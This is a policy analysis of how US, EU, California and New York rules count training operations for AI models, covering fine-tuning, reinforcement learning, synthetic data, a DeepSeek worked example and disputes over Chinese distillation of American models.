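No US export control now depends on the number of operations used to train a model, and the only one that ever did was in the AI Diffusion Rule. Entry 4E091 of the control list would have required companies to get a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule before then. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce it.

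When BIS wrote 4E091, it had to decide which operations count as training, and it went into more detail than several laws now in force do. Developers that offer large models in Europe, California or New York still have to answer the same question, and so do American investors in Chinese AI companies.

### What 4E091 controlled

The license requirement applied to moving the weights, not to training the model. An American developer could have trained a model of any size in Virginia and run it there for foreign customers, since BIS placed no new restrictions on API access. But it would have needed a license to copy the weights to a server in Brazil. A license exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partner countries if they stored the weights securely. BIS would normally have refused licenses for most other recipients.

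Weights trained abroad also fell under the control if the developer had used chips subject to the EAR, as almost any developer at this scale had. These weights stayed under 4E091 even after fine-tuning (a shorter round of training after the main one) or quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits), according to AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

BIS also warned American cloud providers about customers whose parent companies were outside the partner countries. If such a customer was training a model large enough to fall under 4E091, the provider was to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A provider that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

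The figure of 10²⁶ came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". BIS kept the figure, reasoning that a lower threshold would achieve little because copies of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable ones. It also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time.

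Open-weight models were exempt at any size. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for now, the benefits of open weights to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks.

### Which operations BIS counted

BIS defined operations as "mathematical operations used for pre-training and any subsequent training". Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. BIS gave fine-tuning as an example of subsequent training and excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data". Operations used to run the finished model for customers did not count toward the total.

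In a technical note, BIS worked through a single-layer model and reached the same 6 × N × D operations as the rule of thumb used earlier. It told developers to count the operations needed for every step of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". So neither the time chips spend idle nor their theoretical peak speed affects the count.

That phrase also helps in deciding how to count recomputation. If a developer saves memory by recalculating all the intermediate results of the forward pass, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. A run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula then takes about 1.07 × 10²⁶ on the hardware, which is over the threshold. Recomputation is an implementation choice, so BIS's wording supports using the lower figure.

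Unlike TPP, the count also does not depend on precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may finish in half the time, but its count of training operations stays the same.

### Models built on open weights

Many companies start from an open model and train it further on their own data. If they keep the new weights private, the result is a closed model, and most of its training operations were somebody else's. BIS gave these companies an allowance, which law firms reported in different ways:

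| Source | Additional training allowed, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Control list entry in the Federal Register | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of a figure based on the best open model |
| BIS's preamble to the same rule | 2 × 10²⁵, or 25 percent of that figure |
| Perkins Coie | 2.5 × 10²⁵, or 25 percent of the "total training" operations |
| ArentFox Schiff | 2.5 × 10²⁵, or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open model |
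| Mondaq | 10²⁵, or 10 percent of the training operations |

The correct figure is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent, because it appears in the control list entry, which is the regulation itself. It also fits the rest of the entry, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold. The 2 × 10²⁵ in the preamble looks like a mistake.

Mondaq (2025) may be based on a different text of the rule. BIS posted the rule on its website before the Federal Register published it, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) stated that the published version would prevail over the posted one. An earlier draft would explain the 10 percent figure, but nothing confirms this.

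The difference could have determined whether a company needed a license to export a model's weights. If a company took an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and privately added 2 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. The company would need a license by Mondaq's figures but not under the published text.

BIS applied the 25 percent to the number of operations someone would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods, not to the number the open model's developer actually used. The rule is also easy to misread, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* comes close to the correct reading but misses this distinction. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that others could match with 2 × 10²⁶, the allowance would be 5 × 10²⁵, not 7.5 × 10²⁵. The percentage had no effect until the best open model took more than 10²⁶ operations to match,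 because the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ was higher.

BIS also set a 25 percent limit, with a different base, for the foreign data centers it had vetted to receive large numbers of chips. Outside the partner countries, these data centers could not train a 4E091 model without permission, but they could fine-tune one using up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original, according to AGORA's copy. They could also rent out chips for inference. BIS wrote that it would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. In the remote access rule, BIS has since placed restrictions on such rentals to Chinese companies abroad, but not on American data centers.

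### The exemption that moved

BIS tied the threshold to the progress of open models. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than someone would need, with the best published methods, to match the most advanced open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models was in effect 3 × 10²⁶. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal the weights of a closed model when a better one was free to download.

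The number could go up, but BIS wrote that it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Without this provision, a new method could have brought an exempt model back under control after copies had already gone abroad.

To use the exemption, a developer could classify its own model based on BIS's guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to classify the model. BIS referred to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" for comparing models but did not name the benchmarks.

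In the preamble, BIS described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The regulation instead compared training operations, which could give very different results. BIS noted that closed developers had private methods that got more capability from the same computing. Such a developer could have trained a model better than any open one with fewer operations than the published methods required, and the model would have been exempt.

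Conversely, an open model might match the best closed models after training with only 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That would be a strong reason to stop controlling closed models of similar ability, but the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶ because the open model used so few operations. The exemption would have helped exporters only when somebody published a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

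A foreign developer could also have loosened the American control. If a Chinese company had released an open model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match, American developers could have exported any closed model trained with fewer operations than that. BIS might have accepted this, since the Chinese model would be available everywhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models are getting closer to the most capable closed ones, so by late 2026 BIS would probably have had to compare the two often.

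### Laws now in force

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI. An American fund may not make certain investments in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Above 10²³, it may invest but must notify the Treasury. The rule also bans investment in models for military or mass-surveillance use, however few operations their training used. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations, so the thresholds may change in 2027.

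Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, training that took more than 10²³ operations is a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, images or video.

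California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York amended its act in 2026 to follow California's more closely. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required a model's computing cost to exceed $100 million.

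| Law | Threshold in operations | Stages counted | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury outbound investment rule | 10²³ to notify, 10²⁵ for a ban (10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Computing used to train the model, with no list of stages | Keep American money and expertise out of Chinese AI development |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ for systemic risk, 10²³ as a sign of a general-purpose model | All activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety of models on the European market |
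| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Transparency and incident reporting |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Largely as in California | Transparency and incident reporting |

Only the Treasury rule restricts dealings with China, and it restricts investment, not exports. The other three apply equally to Chinese and American developers. None of the four determines whether a supplier may rent chips to ByteDance.

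The European Commission lets a developer estimate the total from the model's design, as BIS did with its formula, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilization and running time. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent. Recomputation alone can make the two results differ by a third, so a developer near a threshold should record which method it used.

### Whose operations count after fine-tuning

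In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A small company that fine-tunes this model might add 10²¹. Training the new model would then have taken more than 10²⁵ operations in total, of which the company performed about 0.003 percent.

The Commission's guidelines protect this company because someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The allowance under 4E091 would have been almost twice as large, at 2.5 × 10²⁵.

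The Treasury rule has no such allowance. If a Chinese startup fine-tunes Llama, an American venture fund has to decide whether the startup "develops" a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developing includes "substantive modification", and the threshold applies to the model, not to the startup's own computing. On a literal reading, the fund can't invest even if the startup's training cost only a few thousand dollars. The fund could argue that light fine-tuning is not a substantive modification, but it would be taking a legal risk.

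California counts the operations used in the original training run and in later changes to the model. On a literal reading, a company that briefly fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations has a frontier model of its own. The revenue test spares small companies from most of the consequences, but a large bank that did the same would find it harder to argue that it was not a frontier developer.

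### Failed runs, experiments and merged models

If a model's error suddenly jumps during training, the developer may return to weights saved a week earlier and continue with different settings. BIS did not mention this case in 4E091. The control covered the weights of a model "trained utilizing" a certain number of operations, which suggests leaving out the operations from the lost week, since they did not help produce the final weights.

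Developers also train many small models to choose a design before the main run. These experiments can use more computing in total than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than training the models it released. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and experiments from the computing time it published for its V3 model.

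There is a good reason to leave experiments out of a model's total. What a developer learns from them may be used in several later models, and no obvious rule would divide the operations among those models. A developer could then avoid counting the first half of a large run by calling it an experiment, but tracing the weights prevents most of this. If the final model started from the weights of an earlier run, that run was part of its training, whatever the developer called it.

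Merging models makes it harder to count the operations behind the weights. A developer can train several versions of one model, each on a different skill, and average their weights into a single model. The averaging takes almost no computing. If a base model takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and each of four versions takes another 10²⁵, each version has 9 × 10²⁵ operations behind it. The merged model has 1.2 × 10²⁶ if the developer counts the base model's operations once, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ if the developer counts them again for each version.

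Counting each operation once gives the most sensible answer, 1.2 × 10²⁶. All four rounds of training shaped the merged weights, but the base model was trained only once. In 4E091, BIS applied this principle to models that generate data for one another, writing that no training operation should be counted twice. It did not expressly apply the principle to merging.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It receives a problem, such as a piece of code to repair, and writes several answers, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely, then repeats the process with the updated model. Developers have used this method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

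When a model is trained on its own attempts at a task, generating those attempts is inference and takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Training on that token takes about 6 more. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, generation takes about 8 operations per parameter for each token used, counting the discarded attempts. Training still takes 6, so generation accounts for more than half the total.

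Counting the operations used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning can put a model over a threshold. For example, a developer might pre-train a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, then use reinforcement learning and keep one attempt in four. If generating the attempts takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations and learning from them takes 2.4 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.26 × 10²⁶. Without the operations used to generate the attempts, the total is 9.4 × 10²⁵.

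The better reading of 4E091 is that the operations used to generate the model's attempts counted. BIS asked for the operations needed for "all steps" of pre-training and subsequent training, and a model can't learn from its attempts until it has made them. A developer could have argued that the attempts were data, and that BIS had excluded collecting data from the count, but the phrase "collection and curation" more naturally describes gathering and filtering text that already exists. BIS also had a separate provision for model-generated data, so it evidently didn't mean to exclude all such data from the count.

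The laws now in force mostly support counting the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't mention the attempts specifically. The EU counts activities meant to improve a model before deployment, which is the only purpose of generating attempts. The Treasury's wording, "trained using a quantity of computing power", is broad enough to include the attempts but doesn't settle whether they count.

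It is unclear whether some supporting operations count. When a model practices writing software, other computers run its code to see whether it works. Those operations are mostly not performed on the model, and any developer would find them hard to count. The case is stronger for counting the operations of the model that scores the attempts. Training needs the scores as much as the attempts, so a cautious developer would include those operations.

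### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about its V3 and R1 models for outsiders to count their operations. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

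Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations, eighteen times too many. V3 would then appear to exceed the 10²⁵ thresholds in the EU and Treasury rules, although its training took only a third of that threshold.

R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3's base version with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published the chip hours for this stage in a *Nature* paper in September 2025, so the number of operations has to be calculated from those hours and the speed of the chips. V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing its 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, or 17 percent of the peak 8-bit speed. The calculations for the other stages below use this as the assumed rate.

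| Stage | H800 hours | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Training V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 5 × 10²² |
| Total | 2,930,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

The three stages specific to R1 add up to 147,000 hours and about 5 percent of the total. Their true share is probably lower, because chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training. Even if every chip had run at its full 8-bit speed throughout these stages, the total would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

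It is hard to decide whether R1's total should include the training of R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the same base as R1 and used some of its answers to prepare data for R1, but R1 did not inherit its weights. Counting only the training that produced R1's weights would exclude R1-Zero and reduce the total to 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. No current threshold is close enough to the total for this difference to matter.

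R1 took 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the Treasury's threshold for notification and below its threshold for a ban. In the EU, R1 counts as a general-purpose model but is not presumed to pose systemic risk. It would have been far below the threshold in 4E091, which did not apply to open weights anyway. DeepSeek could have trained V3 within the computing limit now in § 744.24. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 757 H100s would take about 147 days to repeat V3's pre-training.

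### Frontier runs in 2026

The largest training runs now use more than a hundred times as many operations as R1's. Leading American developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware or from hints about a model's size. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵.

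In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS limited the chips that a vetted company could install in a single country outside the partner group. It set the limits to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to require. The limit for the last quarter of 2026 was 4.27 billion TPP, or about 270,000 H100s. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size performs 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. BIS therefore expected a training run of eight times its threshold to be about a year behind the most advanced models by late 2026.

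Actual clusters are consistent with that forecast. A 90-day run on 100,000 B200s would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits or 1.4 × 10²⁷ at 8 bits. Several American companies have more than 100,000 chips. A reasonable estimate for the largest runs of 2026 is therefore around 10²⁷ operations, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

How reinforcement learning is counted matters much more for these models than it did for R1. When xAI released Grok 4, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. If half of a model's operations come from reinforcement learning, and half of those go into writing attempts, a count that leaves the attempts out misses a quarter of the total. A run of 10²⁷ operations would still be over every threshold. The omission would matter most to developers somewhat behind the frontier, whose models are close to 10²⁶.

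## Deciding whether synthetic data and distillation count

Generating training data with a model is inference, but a developer does it only to train a model on the results. A rule that treats training and inference differently has to classify this work as one or the other, and the choice can change a model's counted training compute severalfold.

### What generating the data costs

Suppose a model trains once on D tokens, all of them synthetic. It has N_S active parameters, meaning those that each token uses, so training takes about 6 × N_S × D operations. The model that writes the data has N_T active parameters and uses about 2 × N_T operations per token. If the developer keeps only a share k of the output, the generator has to write D ÷ k tokens to supply D. Dividing the cost of generation by the cost of training gives:

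generation ÷ training = N_T ÷ (3 × N_S × k)

| Size of the generator relative to the trained model | Share of output kept | Cost of generation relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | All | 0.03 |
| Equal | All | 0.33 |
| Equal | One tenth | 3.3 |
| Ten times | All | 3.3 |
| Ten times | Half | 6.7 |

Most developers mix synthetic data with other text. If a fifth of the training tokens are synthetic, generation takes a fifth of the compute shown in the table. Reasoning models can increase the compute needed. If a generator produces 9,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,000-token answer, and the developer trains only on the answers, k is 0.1 even if the developer keeps every answer.

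These ratios are large enough to determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. For example, training a model might take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, using data from a generator ten times its size, with half the output kept. Generating that data would take another 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The training run alone is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, but the total is more than twice that threshold.

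### Generated data under 4E091

Read alone, BIS's exclusion of "collection and curation" from the 4E091 count might have covered generated data, because a developer that has a model write a million math problems is in a sense collecting them. But BIS dealt with generated data in a separate technical note, which had two steps:

- If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single generator, the operations that the generator used to write the data counted too.
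- If the generator's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train the generator counted as well.

"Published" in the EAR broadly means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A data set that anyone could download would have qualified, but not answers that a company bought through an API and kept private.

Under the second step, a small model could legally count as a very large one. Suppose an American developer trained a private model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and used it to generate the training data for a smaller model, which took only 10²⁴ operations to train. The smaller model's total would have been over 3 × 10²⁶, so its weights would have come under 4E091. BIS presumably wanted to stop companies from using a controlled model to train a nearly equal one that they could export freely.

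Under the 10 percent test, none of the generator's operations counted at 9 percent, and all of them counted at 11 percent. BIS treated different versions of one model as a single generator. If several private models supplied the data for more than 10 percent of the training, BIS counted the training of only the one with the largest total. That provision seems to add the generators' shares together, though a developer could have argued that each had to exceed 10 percent by itself.

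The technical note also conflicted with BIS's conditions for vetted foreign data centers, which restricted training but allowed inference. A data center in Brazil that generated half the training data for a 4E091 model would have been doing permitted inference under those conditions while adding to the model's training operations under the note.

### What the EU includes

A recital of the EU's AI Act lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities whose computing counts toward the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that if the data is not publicly accessible, the developer has to count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded output. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100,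 because it needed all of them to find the 10. By the same logic, it should count the forward passes that produced the generator's reasoning before an answer, even if the student model isn't trained on that reasoning.

The Commission lets developers leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may look the same as any other public text;
- failed experiments in generating data, if the developer discards the results;
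- the training of a parent model used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning.

A failed experiment may be hard to distinguish from heavy filtering, where a developer keeps only a small share of the data it generates. A developer that generates a billion math problems and keeps the best million has to count the compute used to generate all of them. It can exclude that compute if it finds the problems useless and starts again, because that is a failed experiment.

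The exclusion for public data also gives developers a reason to publish their data. In the earlier example, publishing the data set would cut the total from 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations to 3 × 10²⁴. The Commission's reason for the exclusion makes sense for a company that collected the text from the web and can't tell who or what wrote it. That reason is much weaker when the company generated the text itself, but the guidelines don't distinguish between the two cases.

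The Commission also treats two common ways of making a small model from a large one differently. If a developer deletes part of the large model's weights and retrains the rest, the Commission counts the computing that trained the original weights. If the developer instead starts from random weights and trains on the large model's answers, it can leave out the computing that trained the large model. A company could therefore keep a very large model private, sell only a distilled version, and stay below the 10²⁵ threshold.

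The European Commission can designate such a company's model as posing systemic risk because of the model's capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The *General FAQ* also says that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Generating synthetic data doesn't count toward the lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which helps to identify a general-purpose model. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights.

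### One model under four rules

Suppose a Chinese startup with American investors uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model on private data generated by its own private teacher model. The teacher is ten times larger than the new model and took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Generating the data took another 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the startup kept half of what the teacher generated.

| Rule | Operations counted | Result |
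|---|---|---|
| 4E091 (rescinded) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Over the threshold of 10²⁶ |
| EU AI Act | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | Under 10²⁵, so no presumption of systemic risk |
| Treasury outbound investment rule | 10²⁴, or 7.7 × 10²⁴ with generation | Investors must notify the Treasury either way |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁴, or 7.7 × 10²⁴ with generation | Under 10²⁶ either way |

The results for the Treasury and California rules are for the small model alone. The startup's teacher would exceed both thresholds by itself.

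The Treasury and California rules don't mention synthetic data. Generating a data set before a training run begins doesn't clearly fit any of the stages California lists, and the Treasury's wording leaves open whether it counts, as it does for reinforcement learning.

New York's legislature took another approach in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which was later amended. The version it passed counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. Nobody would have had to add the teacher model's operations to the student's, but regulators would have needed to know where the student's training data came from.

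### Renting chips to write data

Section 744.24 covers chips rented to generate training data just as it does any other rented computing power, so BIS didn't have to classify synthetic data in the remote access rule.

A restricted customer can still generate large amounts of data below the threshold. 757 H100s running the hypothetical model could generate 26 billion tokens a day by the earlier, cautious estimate, or 9.5 trillion in a year, almost two thirds as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A model ten times larger would generate about a tenth as many on the same chips.

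Data generation also divides easily among separate data centers, since copies of the generator don't need to exchange results. The finished data is easy to move because a trillion tokens of text takes up roughly 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and no entry on the US control list covers ordinary text. The threshold therefore limits a large training run much more than it limits generating the data for that run.

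Contractors are a harder case. Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s and runs an open model on them to write, to order, most of the training data for a Chinese developer's model. This looks like "participating in" training, which BIS treats as a form of indirect access, even though the contractor trains nothing and hands over no model. If the contractor instead writes one data set for general sale and two of its fifty buyers are Chinese, it is much harder to say that the computing power was for either of them. BIS has not published guidance on either case.

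### Distillation from another company's model

When a Chinese company trains a model on answers from Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, it pays for those answers from an American company that runs the teacher model for all its customers. The Chinese company doesn't need to rent any chips to run the teacher, and it uses its own computing power only for the student model.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In its February post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It called distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

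Anthropic's later threat report covered at least seven Chinese companies. These are the totals for four of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
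| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba's use of Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, as The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reported. According to Infobae, Anthropic said Alibaba used the results to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models, and separately used Claude to help build training infrastructure and research model designs.

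These campaigns would be expensive for a customer, but they use relatively little computing. Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, but assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's would total about 755 billion tokens. Processing them would take 1.5 × 10²³ operations for a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters, and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for one with a trillion. Even the larger figure is less than a sixth of the EU's threshold.

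On a literal reading of the EU guidelines, Alibaba would have to count those operations for a Qwen model that it offers in Europe, because the guidelines don't require the developer to have run the generator itself. Alibaba would have to guess Claude's size, and the result would seldom change the model's legal status. The much larger number of operations that Anthropic used to train Claude would not count, because the Commission excludes parent models. § 744.24 would not clearly apply, as with other API customers.

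OpenAI has made similar accusations. On 30 September 2026 it said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article also cites a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Nobody has published account records or training data to support that report. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

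### The September 2026 advisory and the replies

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

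The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. The figure does understate what DeepSeek spent, since it covers only the chip time for V3's own training.

The dates in the agencies' case about DeepSeek are inconsistent, however. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list is poor evidence about how DeepSeek trained the originals.

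DeepSeek said in its 2025 *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately added synthetic data to V3's pre-training, but that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, V3 was trained partly on the output of American models, through the kind of public text that the European Commission leaves out of its count.

China's commerce ministry replied to the advisory a day after its release. It called distillation a neutral and common practice, said that American companies extensively distill Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also objected to "unfair terms" in American companies' user agreements, including broad geographical restrictions, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations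 of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* has a full translation of the reply.

The ministry is right about the technique, as Anthropic's February post confirms. Its charge of a double standard is weaker, because a company that distills a Chinese model published under an open license generally has permission, whereas Anthropic says that its Chinese users opened fraudulent accounts to get around a ban. But the US agencies blurred this difference when they listed GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, since OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download and use.

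### How much distillation contributes

American officials and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three offered a measurement, and all had an interest in the answer, since the official was defending a policy and the other two were protecting reputations.

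Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which are better evidence of what distillation involves. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. They translated these to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on them. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass over them took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of what Alibaba had used to train the model.

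A data set that small can't supply most of a model's knowledge, but it can train an already knowledgeable model to work through problems, which may improve it a lot with almost no computing. A former Alibaba engineer gave Reuters a similar explanation of the appeal to developers short of computing power, saying that they pay for one expensive answer and then reuse it many times.

The two assessments can therefore both be right. Distillation may account for much of the recent improvement in Chinese models and still depend on base models that took large clusters to train. DeepSeek, for example, had to pre-train V3 before turning it into R1. Reuters noted that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Export controls that limit training clusters therefore still restrict a company that distills, but distillation lets the company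 get more out of the cluster it has.

### Counting the teacher's compute

The most direct change to the compute laws would be to add the teacher's operations to the student's. 4E091 did this, but its 10 percent threshold would probably not have covered the largest campaign Anthropic has reported. Alibaba's 755 billion tokens would be about 5 percent of a data set the size of V3's. The exchanges would have had to average almost 10,000 tokens to reach 10 percent, unless Alibaba trained on them more than once. A 1 percent threshold would cover such a campaign, but also many companies that use a little generated data for ordinary purposes.

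The student's developer would also need to know how many operations went into training the teacher, a figure that leading American developers rarely publish. Because 4E091 exempted open weights, it would not have covered most of the Chinese models in question, no matter how their developers trained them.

Today, counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would matter most under the Treasury's investment rule. If the teacher was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, any student would exceed the threshold for a ban. A startup that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand answers from Claude would then face the same ban as one that had trained a frontier model from scratch. Treating the two alike is hard to justify unless the rule also considers how much the student learned from those answers, which nobody can measure reliably.

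### Restricting access to the outputs

Companies that sell access to their models can act sooner, because they see the requests. The three agencies recommended that American developers detect suspicious use, share information with one another and with cloud platforms, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. But a developer that wrongly suspected an honest customer would be giving that customer worse answers without telling them.

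According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent, but Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it detects. The article's sources also said the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies toward OpenAI, whose defenses were looser. If so, much of the reduction came from distillers moving to another provider. The agencies' answer is for developers to share information, but the defenses of the least careful large provider will limit how well that works.

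The government could make these restrictions legally binding by requiring a license for access to a model, but its June 2026 letters to Anthropic showed that this can also cut off honest customers. BIS's earlier rules offer little help against distillation, which requires only a model's answers. According to AGORA's copy, the AI Diffusion Rule required vetted data centers that stored 4E091 weights to monitor and limit how fast information could leave through any interface to the weights, but those limits were meant to stop someone from copying the weights themselves.

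Access restrictions can't control the use of models that American companies have already published, or recover answers that distillers have already collected. Distillers can copy those answers and use them to train later models.

### Contracts and sanctions

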